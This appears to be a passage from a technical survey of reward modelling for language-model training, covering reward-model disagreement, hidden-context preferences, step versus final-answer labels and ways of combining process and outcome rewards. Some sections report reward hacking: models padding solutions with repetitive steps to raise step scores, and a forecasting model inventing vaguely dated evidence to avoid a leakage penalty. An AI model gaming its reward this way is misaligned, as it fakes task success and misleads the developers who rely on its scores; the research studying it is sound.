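Reward models trained on the same data can also disagree with each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models several times with different random seeds. Two copies with the same settings ranked 15% to 19% of response pairs in opposite orders. With the standard pairwise loss, the accuracy of five copies ranged from 62.5% to 71.4%. Such a difference could easily exceed the improvement a developer is trying to measure.

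*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared the scores that ten reward models gave to the same response. The scores typically had a variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is a large disagreement, because in a standard reward model a 2-point gap between two responses corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The gap between a preferred and a rejected response also varied across models, so their scores differed by more than a constant.

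However, the ten models shared one language model, which the researchers froze after some initial training, and differed only in their final layers of 2,048 weights each. Those layers were trained for half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights. Fully separate models would also differ in the language model itself.

Disagreement between reward models can be a useful warning. Banerjee and colleagues made PPO more cautious about responses on which the reward models disagreed. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with each version of PPO and scored the results with a larger reward model. The average scores were about the same, but 29% of the ordinary PPO runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the cautious runs.

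### Labels with different unstated criteria

A reward model can also go wrong when its labels follow different criteria and its input doesn't show which one applies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It might be the annotator's tastes, or whether the annotator was told to choose the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

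They proved that standard preference learning combines such labels by Borda count, a voting rule. With $n$ responses, the Borda count of response $a$ is the average probability that a label prefers it to another response:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the learned scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

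#### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a long explanation (A), a short explanation (B) or one sentence (C). Annotators who want detail provide 60% of the labels and rank the answers A, B, C. Annotators who want something easy to read provide the other 40% and rank the answers B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Learned score |
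|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, long explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B, short explanation | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C, one sentence | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

The learned scores are the best fit to these percentages, with C's score fixed at zero. B gets the highest score, although A ranks above B in 60% of the labels and above C in 60%. The reward model's scores predict that B ranks above A in 58% of the labels, but the true figure is 40%.

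B wins because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would have won. Reinforcement learning would therefore steer the chatbot towards short or long explanations depending on whether annotators had also seen one-sentence answers.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head. It also repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an endless number of responses and changes as developers collect more data.

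Annotators could also exploit the rule. If those who want detail falsely ranked B below C, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

#### Strong preferences in a minority

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while low-income students badly need to know about the grants.

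Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning them benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the labels favour leaving them out, so the reward model scores the answer without them higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$.

Comparisons give the same ranking as the average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, but no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, because a model trained to predict them learns the average.

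#### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset in which half the labels marked the more helpful response as better and half marked the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model scored a harmful response higher on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and how often it scored the more helpful response higher on harmless prompts.

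| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Although the two criteria often disagree about which response is better, the mixed model scored between the other two on both measures.

The researchers also trained reward models to output a range of plausible scores for each response. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels, and 53% with both. The drop shows that the combined labels follow mixed criteria, even if nobody recorded which criterion each label followed. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range reduced how often the model preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, without changing helpfulness accuracy.

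### How this compares with split rewards

Wang and colleagues don't cite Shen's paper, so the connection is only an analogy. The problem in Shen's paper is that a single reward model misjudges related inputs. When a training set mixes process and outcome rewards, the two reward rules can each work as intended and still give the same judgement different rewards.

| | Inconsistent reward model | Split rewards |
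|---|---|---|
| Source of the inconsistency | Errors in one learned scorer | A different rule for each part of the data |
| Can it make a worse response score higher than a better one? | Yes | No, but one rule scores sound and flawed critiques equally |
| Would a perfect scorer remove it? | Yes | No |
| Direct test | Change or reword the prompt | Score the same response with both rules |

A reward model fails Contrast Instructions when it responds too little to a meaningful difference between prompts. Split rewards have almost the opposite problem, because they depend on whether an annotator happened to write a critique, which shouldn't matter. The rewording test in *RMGAP* is a closer match to split rewards, because two prompts with the same meaning should lead to the same ranking.

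Shen's chatbot result is weak evidence that split rewards do harm, because a more consistent reward model is also more accurate, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of consistency from that of accuracy. Shen's standard reward model sometimes scored an answer to the wrong question above an answer to the right one, whereas neither of Wang's reward definitions ever scores a worse judgement above a better one.

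Hidden context is a better comparison, since the judge couldn't see which rule applied. But the result about Borda count only partly applies. Split rewards are numerical, so training roughly averages the two rules, as a model trained on ratings would. Even a reward model trained on comparisons under the two rules would learn the right order. With half the labels from each rule and ties split evenly, a sound critique would beat a flawed one 75% of the time, and both would always beat a wrong verdict.

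The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment also makes Wang's result more surprising. Its two criteria conflicted more seriously than Wang's two rules, yet the reward model trained on both still performed between the models trained on only one. Wang's judges did worse with split rewards than with outcome rewards alone. Training a reward model on fixed labels differs from reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't rule out interference, but it suggests that conflicting criteria aren't enough to cause it.

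The most transferable practical lesson is to measure consistency directly, because accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed when Shen's reward models became more consistent, and developers can't tell from a finished judge's benchmark scores what its training rewarded. They could sample judgements from the labelled half, score each with and without its human critique, and count how often the choice of rule changes the sign of its advantage.

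The remedies apply less well to split rewards. ConvexDA makes a scorer less sensitive to wording, but it can't add a critique bonus that the rule leaves out. RewardFusion is a closer fit because it uses scores from similar examples, but it assumes that a reward model can already score the new response.

Real training runs can have both problems at once. The language model that computes Wang's critique score makes some mistakes, so it may score two equally good critiques differently even within the labelled half. MetaRM is itself a learned reward model, so it could make the kinds of mistakes Shen's group found.

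## Training one reward model on step labels and final-answer labels

Developers who train a reward model may also have step labels for only a few solutions and just a checked final answer for the rest. Pooling the two kinds of label can mix 1s that mean different things, even though both kinds usually come as a 1 or a 0 attached to part of a solution.

### Three meanings of a step label

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. The right answer is 3 bags. A model writes:

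1. 4 trays of 12 rolls make 48 rolls.
2. After selling 30, the baker has 28 left.
3. But 28 and 30 make 58, not 48, so the baker has 18 left.
4. 18 rolls fill 4 bags.

A person could mark each step right or wrong. A program could cut the solution off after each step, have a model finish it eight times, and count the completions that reach 3 bags. Or it could check only the final answer and give every step the same label. With made-up counts for the completions, the labels are:

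| Step | Is this step correct? | Successful completions | Can the solution still succeed? | Was the final answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Step 2 is wrong, but two completions correct the mistake, so the solution can still succeed from there. Steps 1 and 3 are correct even though the final answer is wrong. A reward model trained on all three columns as if they were the same kind of label gets conflicting target scores for the same step.

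Step labels also need a definition of "correct", because a step can do sound arithmetic on a wrong number, as step 3 would have if it had divided 28 by 6 without a slip. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by predicting only where the first error occurs. The annotators who produced PRM800K, the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, stopped at the first error, so they would have labelled steps 1 and 2 here and left the others blank.

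### Copying the final label to every step

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) showed that a reward model trained by copying the final answer's label to every step learns to estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. This target is well defined even though the copied labels mark correct steps as failures when the final answer is wrong.

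Let $x$ be the start of a solution, $y_i$ the final label of the $i$-th training solution that begins with $x$, and $f(x)$ the reward model's score. Training minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(x) - y_i\right)^2$$

and the best score is the average label:

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{solutions starting with } x \text{ that end correctly}}{\text{all solutions starting with } x}$$

If ten solutions begin with the baker's 48 rolls and seven end correctly, the best score for that step is 0.7, the average of their final-answer labels. This average estimates the chance of eventual success from that step, though no single label describes the step well. A reward model that estimates this chance is called a value model.

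Long openings rarely recur word for word, so the value model has to generalise from similar ones. It also estimates the chance of success for the model that wrote the training solutions. A model that is better at catching its own mistakes would have a higher chance of success after step 2.

An estimate of future success is useful for search, where a program generates several possible next steps and keeps the most promising. Yu and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, a puzzle where four numbers are combined to make 24. Search with their value model solved 78.7% of the puzzles, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 ordinary solutions. A tutor showing a student where the reasoning went wrong would instead need to know whether each step is correct.

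### Sampled labels and human labels

Sampling completions is a more direct way to estimate the chance of success. Developers turn the results into either a hard label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds, or a soft label, which is the share that succeed.

Hard labels often overrate weak partial solutions. With eight completions, a partial solution with only a 10% chance of success still gets a label of 1 about 57% of the time. Soft labels are noisy, because a true chance of 50% often produces three or five successes out of eight. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as a count of successes rather than as the exact probability.

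Many teams have used sampled labels as a cheap replacement for human judgements of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in a test portion of PRM800K. Across the seven models used to generate completions, the hard labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did not solve the problem, as a 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63% agreement, less than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

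A wrong step gets a good label when a completion repairs it, and a correct step gets a bad label when every completion fails at a later step. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of this error to the limitations of the model that writes the completions.

In one example from Xie's group, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A reward model trained on the sampled labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. The researchers then had a language model look for completions that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. Training on the corrected labels lowered the step's score to 42.6.

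Their example of a correct step with a low score is less convincing. The step converts a base-3 number to 23 and scores only 40.3, but as printed it contains a wrong digit before reaching the right total.

The corrected labels also improved results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that no step is wrong. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores close to zero. Average F1 rose from 30 to 44, then to 57 after further rounds in which the reward model's score replaced any label that differed greatly from it.

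Xie and colleagues call the original disagreements noise, but some of them arise because the labels mean different things. Two successes out of eight is a good label for step 2 of the baker's solution if it measures whether the solution can still succeed, but it is an error if a developer reads it as a judgement of the step.

### Adding step labels to a model trained on outcomes

An early attempt to add step labels to outcome training brought no benefit. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on final labels alone and read step scores off it afterwards. The reward for a response $y$ is

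$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The logarithm turns the total into a sum over tokens, so each step's reward is the part that comes from its own tokens. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit process reward model.

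Yuan's group then gave the reward model a second round of training on sampled step labels. When it picked the best of several solutions to competition maths problems, average accuracy went from 49.3% to 49.2%. The individual scores in the same table average 50.4% and 50.1%, which also show no improvement. The group warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better.

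The labels may also have measured the wrong thing for that model. An implicit step reward measures how much a step changes the expected outcome, while a hard sampled label shows whether success is still possible after the step. Step 2 of the baker's solution cuts the chance of success from 7 in 8 to 2 in 8, but its hard label is 1, so the extra training would have raised the reward for a harmful step.

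Later results for EurusPRM, another implicit process reward model, are hard to interpret because they conflict. Its second version added supervision from a stronger model. Xie and colleagues list ProcessBench scores of 31.2 for the first version and 31.3 for the second, while Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list 34.5 and 46.6. The same test wouldn't give the same two models both a 12-point gain and almost none, so the two tables probably reflect different ways of turning scores into verdicts.

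### Separate scores for correctness and future success

A reward model can learn from both kinds of label if it has a separate output for each. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built one called BiRM. One output predicts whether the current step is correct, using labels from a language model. The other predicts the chance of eventual success, using sampled completions. Each output has its own loss, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two.

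With a 7-billion-parameter base model, BiRM picked a correct solution 68.3% of the time on average over three maths benchmarks. A model with only the correctness output and a model trained only on sampled labels each reached 66.3%. With two other base models, BiRM beat the correctness-only model by 1.1 and 2.6 points.

Every training solution in BiRM had both step labels and a final-answer label, so the results don't show what happens when most solutions lack step labels. Averaging two imperfect scores can also help regardless of what they measure.

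### Reasoning State Propagation

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, worked with partly labelled data. Their method, RSP, treats a partial solution as being in one of two states: valid, or containing an error that nobody has fixed yet. For each step $t$, the reward model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$ (the chance that the step spoils a valid solution) and a repair probability $\beta_t$ (the chance that it fixes an invalid one). The probability that the solution is valid after the step is

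$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

starting from $p_0 = 1$. For the baker's solution, plausible predictions would give:

| Step | Break probability | Repair probability | Probability of a valid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 48 rolls | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2. 28 left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3. Corrected to 18 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 4. 4 bags | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Step labels train $p_t$ at the steps that have them. A final-answer label directly trains only the last value. That value depends on all the earlier ones, so the label also affects the earlier predictions, but it doesn't require every step to have the same label as the answer.

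The researchers used a random 20% of PRM800K for step labels and three times as many solutions with only a final label. They compared RSP with other ways of using the data, all with the same 4-billion-parameter base model:

| Training | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) | Guiding a search | Choosing the best response | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 56.6 | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.0% |
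| Final label copied to every step | 37.6 | 70.0% | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Step labels plus pseudo-labels | 2.1 | 57.2% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| Step labels, with final labels at the last step | 61.5 | 69.3% | 73.6% | 63.1% |
| RSP | 65.8 | 72.2% | 74.4% | 65.4% |

The first two rows fit the difference in meaning. Step labels were much better for finding errors, and copied final labels for search. Putting the final labels at the last step, where they belong, kept nearly all the benefit for search and also improved error-finding. RSP's more elaborate model added another three to four points on both tasks.

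Label placement made a large difference even without step labels. RSP trained on final labels alone scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.6 for the model trained with those labels copied to every step, though the two models also differ in design.

#### Why the pseudo-labels failed

The pseudo-label model filled in some of the missing step labels with its own scores. Whenever its score for an unlabelled step was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, it trained on that score as if it were a true label. It did this from the start of training, before it had learned much, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves.

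The F1 score of 2.1 suggests that the reward model gave almost every solution the same verdict. For four of the six models whose responses it ranked, the accuracy of its choices was within 0.2 points of the accuracy of a single response.

Xie's group also trained a reward model on its own predictions, and theirs improved. But they first trained a version on labels for every step, and only then began replacing those labels, using graded scores rather than 0s and 1s. The failure in Gan's experiment is therefore a reason to distrust an untrained model's confidence, but not predicted labels in general.

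#### How far the final label reaches

The final label's influence fades quickly as it passes back through the solution. A change in the valid-state probability before step $t$ changes the probability after it by a factor of

$$\kappa_t = 1 - \alpha_t - \beta_t$$

and the effect over several steps is the product of these factors. In the trained model, the median factor was 0.092. Two typical steps would therefore leave less than 1% of the original influence, although some steps pass on much more.

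Even so, this weak signal seems to matter. When the researchers stopped the final label from training the earlier break and repair predictions, search accuracy fell by 6.7 points and ProcessBench F1 by 4.0. Holding the repair probability at zero lowered them by 3.3 and 1.3 points, respectively.

RSP's advantage in reinforcement learning is less secure than its average suggests, because it comes entirely from one benchmark. Gan and colleagues used the step scores only when all eight answers to a problem were wrong, as in VeriGate. RSP averaged 65.4% over six maths benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for ordinary GRPO. On AIME, a short competition exam, RSP scored 38.9% and GRPO 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, RSP averaged 70.7% and GRPO 70.9%.

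The final-answer labels were also cleaner than those from a simple answer check. Their source had used a large reward model to keep only high-confidence examples, which removes many solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Adding more of these labels improved search and reinforcement learning but did little to improve results on ProcessBench, so they don't seem to replace step labels for finding errors.

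### Learning to judge steps from final verdicts

A reward model can learn a lot about steps from final-answer labels if it has to reason before it scores. Fan and colleagues trained a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and then gives a verdict on the final answer. Its only reward was 1 for a correct verdict. Since GRPO reinforces whole rollouts, training also reinforced the step labels that came with correct verdicts.

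Training on 3,200 solutions with final-answer labels but no step labels raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Two earlier methods that also learned step scores from final-answer labels reached 41.5 and 45.3 with about 60 times as much data.

Fan's group give a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

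$Z$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is the true step labels, $D$ is whether the answer is right, $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts writing, and $P_e$ is the model's error rate on verdicts. $I$ measures shared information and $H$ measures uncertainty, both in bits. If both verdicts are equally likely at first (1 bit), the model ends up wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine whether the answer is right (0 bits), the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

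The last term explains why the method suits mathematics. When an agent fails a task because it never looked something up, each step it took may still be correct, so the outcome provides little information about the steps. On a benchmark of such tasks, the share of solutions in which the model found the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points.

The method can also go wrong in mathematics. One 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts kept improving while its step judgements peaked early and then got worse. The judges in *R-Align* similarly gave slightly better verdicts but worse reasons. Training on final labels improves step judgements only while checking the steps is the model's best way to reach the verdict.

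### Consistency within one response

Some researchers use "consistency" for a relationship between scores within a single response. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, start from the idea that a partial response is worth the average of its possible continuations. If the next token has a 95% probability, the scores before and after it should differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

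The method adds a loss that gives every partial response the label of the whole response. The loss gives more weight to a position when the next token was predictable and when the neighbouring position's score already agrees with the label, so neighbouring scores tend to move together. Each position is a single token, so the method doesn't require dividing the response into steps.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, this raised accuracy from 73.0% to 75.8% with 40,000 training examples. Removing the token probabilities lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, while removing the neighbour's score lowered it by 2.3, so the predictability of the next token contributed less than one might expect from the theory. A chatbot trained with the new reward model won 50.6% of comparisons and lost 47.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with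 about 500 prompts.

This kind of consistency makes sense for estimates of future success but not for step correctness. In the baker's solution, step 2 is wrong and step 3 is right, no matter how predictable the words between them are. Smoothness within a response also has little to do with reward consistency across a training set, since a reward model could give smooth scores within every response and still score the same behaviour differently on different prompts.

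### Recording what each label means

A column of 1s and 0s doesn't show which question each label answers, a problem it shares with preference labels that follow unstated criteria. Developers can avoid it by storing a few more details and training each type of label on its own target:

| Label | Details to keep | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Human step label | The definition of a correct step, and whether the annotator stopped at the first error | Step correctness, only at the labelled steps |
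| Sampled completions | The model that wrote them, how many it wrote, and how many succeeded | Chance of eventual success |
| Checked final answer | How it was checked, and any filtering of the solutions | The final state, or a separate estimate of success at every step |

Developers should not fill in missing labels. If a developer gave every unlabeled step after the first error a zero, the baker's correct third step would count as a mistake. The developer can instead leave those steps out of the reward model's loss.

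Training a policy is harder because every rollout needs a reward. Splitting the rewards in Wang's experiment had the same effect as setting each missing critique score to zero.

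## Combining both rewards on every example

Combining both rewards on every example avoids those missing scores, so the reward is consistent across the training set. But the process and outcome scores can still rank rollouts differently, and this disagreement can now affect the reward on any prompt instead of only on the labelled ones.

Combining both rewards on every example is easiest to study in mathematics, because a process reward model can score any solution and a verifier can check any answer. In some mathematics experiments, training with a perfectly consistent combined reward still produced worse results than training with outcome rewards alone.

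### How a wrong solution can outscore a correct one

The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w \times \text{average step score} + (1 - w) \times \text{outcome}$$

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, step scores run from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the process weight.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a wrong but well-written solution. The problem asks for the largest possible value of

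$$\frac{ab + bc + cd}{a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75, but the true maximum is about 0.81. Apart from that assumption, the solution was orderly and plausible, and its process score was 0.736.

Suppose another solution is correct but so terse that its process score is only 0.46. Their rewards depend on the weight:

| Solution | Process score | Outcome | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.8 |
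|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but well written | 0.736 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Correct but terse | 0.46 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

A wrong solution earns more than a correct one when its process score is higher by more than $(1-w)/w$, where $w$ is the weight on the process score. At a weight of 0.8, the lead has to be more than 0.25. At 0.5 or below, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible when scores run from 0 to 1.

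Averaging step scores also rewards padding. A five-step solution with one fatal error might score 1 on four steps and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.8. Adding fifteen true but trivial steps would raise the average to 0.95 without fixing the error. PURE scores a solution by its worst step, which removes this incentive.

A small process weight prevents wrong solutions from outscoring correct ones, but it doesn't help when all eight rollouts are wrong. The outcome term is then the same for all eight, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 0.8. Training then reinforces the wrong solutions whose steps score highest.

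In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same reward formula on every problem, adding 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. All three models they trained this way scored lower than the same models trained on outcome rewards alone. The worst case was LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 15.7% over five maths benchmarks instead of 23.6%. The process reward model was trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it was probably less reliable on LLaMA's.

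The researchers attribute the losses to reward hacking. Solutions grew steadily longer, with repetitive steps that raised the average step score, and the model's outputs lost almost all their variety. Adding process scores can therefore leave a model worse off than using outcome rewards alone, even when every problem has the same reward definition, as in these runs.

### Which score controls the update

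The process weight is a poor guide to how much the process score affects training. Let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_O$ be the standard deviations of the process and outcome scores within a group of rollouts, and $\sigma_R$ that of the combined reward. Subtracting the mean from the weighted sum and dividing by $\sigma_R$ gives

$$A = \frac{w\,\sigma_P}{\sigma_R} A_P + \frac{(1-w)\,\sigma_O}{\sigma_R} A_O$$

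where $A_P$ and $A_O$ are the advantages that each score would give on its own. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the fractions in front of them show how much each score counts. A score that barely varies within the group has little influence, even if its weight is large.

This decomposition comes from Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, who call the problem scale dominance. Suppose the two scores have equal weights and the process scores for a problem cluster tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The influence of the process score then depends on how many of the eight answers are correct:

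| Correct answers | Standard deviation of outcomes | Influence of process score relative to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | Only the process score counts |

A fixed weight therefore acts like a different weight on each prompt. The process score has little effect on the update for problems of medium difficulty, but it determines the update for very easy or very hard ones. Although the reward for a given solution is consistent across the training set, the strength and direction of the update vary.

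### Switching between the two rewards

Zhang and Stadie had to combine two scores that can conflict. They trained models to predict past events using only information from before a cut-off date. In one task, the model had to rank five companies by their share returns over six months. The model lists dated evidence, explains its reasoning and makes a prediction. One score, a kind of process reward, falls as the number of claims from after the cut-off rises, and the other is an outcome reward for the prediction. A model that remembers what happened can use that knowledge to predict well, so the same answer can get a high outcome reward and a low process reward.

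Their first version used a weighted sum, and the weight on the leakage score fell from 0.95 to 0.80 during training. Within 50 steps, the model began inventing vague evidence with safe dates, and the share of its evidence that it used in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%. By step 200, more than 90% of its outputs had an invalid format, up from 2%.

In this run, the pressure to avoid leaks seems to have outweighed everything else. The failure therefore doesn't demonstrate the scale dominance that worried Zhang and Stadie, who argue that differences in prediction quality would outweigh the leakage score.

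The final method chooses one score for each group of twelve answers. If any of the twelve contains a leaked claim, the reward for each answer is

$$e^{-0.5 \times \text{number of leaked claims}}$$

plus a small bonus for clean answers with good evidence. An answer with no leaks earns about 1, and an answer with one leak earns 0.61. Predictions count only if all twelve answers are clean. If each answer has a 20% chance of leaking, only 7% of groups qualify, but at 5% more than half do. Training therefore concentrates on leaks at first and moves on to predictions as the leaks become rarer.

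Zhang and Stadie prefer this to a weighted sum because the two scores never compete within a group, and because a single leak invalidates the whole test. With a weighted sum, an accurate enough prediction could make up for a leak.

Switching is a form of split reward. Two clean answers, one with a good prediction and one with a bad one, can earn the same reward if another answer in their group leaks, and different rewards if none does. As in VeriGate, the choice of reward depends on how the model has just performed. In Wang's experiment, it depended on whether a comparison had a human critique, which doesn't indicate what the judge needs to learn.

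The switch also gives no more protection against conflict within a group than Wang's judges already had, since all eight judgements of a comparison shared one reward definition. Any conflict has to arise between groups, when training adds their updates together. Zhang and Stadie's proof allows for such conflict, since it guarantees that leaks will decline only while the updates from leaking groups outweigh any interference from the others.

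The method reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, depending on the model and task. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from switching. An early version with the switch broke down on one model by step 63, and the final version also caps format penalties and checks the amount of evidence and reasoning.

### Using process scores to choose rollouts

Ye's group wanted the benefit of process scores without paying the model for them. Their method, the Process Consistency Filter or PROF, uses the scores only to decide which rollouts to train on:

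1. Sample more solutions than needed, for example eight when training will use four.
2. Separate the correct solutions from the wrong ones.
3. Decide how many of each to keep, as close to equal numbers as possible. With five correct and three wrong, PROF keeps two of each.
4. Keep the correct solutions with the highest average step scores.
5. Keep the wrong solutions with the lowest average step scores, or choose them at random.
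6. Train on the remaining solutions with outcome rewards.

One of their examples shows the kind of solution the filter is meant to remove. A problem asks how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighs the two lightest against the two heaviest, which provides no useful information because the sides should be unequal anyway, but it still gives the correct answer, two. An outcome reward reinforces this solution, while PROF would probably drop it in favour of better-reasoned ones.

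The paper also gives a simple account of why outcome rewards leave this problem unsolved. Suppose valid reasoning always leads to the correct answer and invalid reasoning does so with probability $\epsilon$. If the model reasons validly a share $\alpha$ of the time, its expected outcome reward is

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1 - \alpha)$$

so each gain in valid reasoning raises the reward by only $1 - \epsilon$ times as much. In mathematics $\epsilon$ is usually small. For a judge that guesses between two responses it is about 0.5, so half the incentive to reason well disappears.

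On every model, PROF did better than blending, and at least one version of PROF beat outcome rewards alone. The table gives average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Untrained | Outcome rewards only | Blended reward | PROF, wrong solutions chosen at random | PROF, wrong solutions chosen by step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
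| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The LLaMA results again suggest that the step scores were unreliable. Using the scores to choose among wrong solutions left that model less than a point below outcome-only training, compared with almost eight points for blending. A bad score can make PROF drop a useful solution, but it can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

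The filter is only moderately accurate. Before training, 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct solutions contained flawed reasoning, according to a Claude model that checked them. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would remove 50% on average. After training, 6% of correct test solutions were flawed with PROF and 8% with outcome rewards alone.

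The model also can't learn anything under PROF from a problem it always solves, because the solutions PROF keeps all earn the same reward. PROF needs extra sampling too, although Ye and colleagues report that it still beat outcome-only training by almost two points when both had the same computing budget.

### Keeping wrong answers from gaining process credit

Outcome gating, which Wang's group used, gives wrong answers no reward for their reasoning. But it does not fix scale dominance, because GRPO still normalises a single combined score. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) normalises the two scores separately and then adds the resulting advantages.

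A language model scores the reasoning in each correct solution as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor problems) or 1 (fully correct). The outcome advantage is calculated across all eight solutions, while the process advantage is calculated across only the correct ones and set to zero for wrong ones.

Take the familiar group of eight with four sound correct solutions, two flawed correct ones and two wrong ones, and let the flawed ones have a process score of 0.5. The table compares PAPO with a gated reward that multiplies the two scores and normalises the result once:

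| Solution | Multiplied reward, normalised once | PAPO's outcome advantage | PAPO's process advantage | PAPO's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and sound | +0.90 | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct but flawed | −0.30 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | −1.51 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

Both methods rank the solutions in the same order, but PAPO discourages the flawed correct solutions almost three times as strongly.

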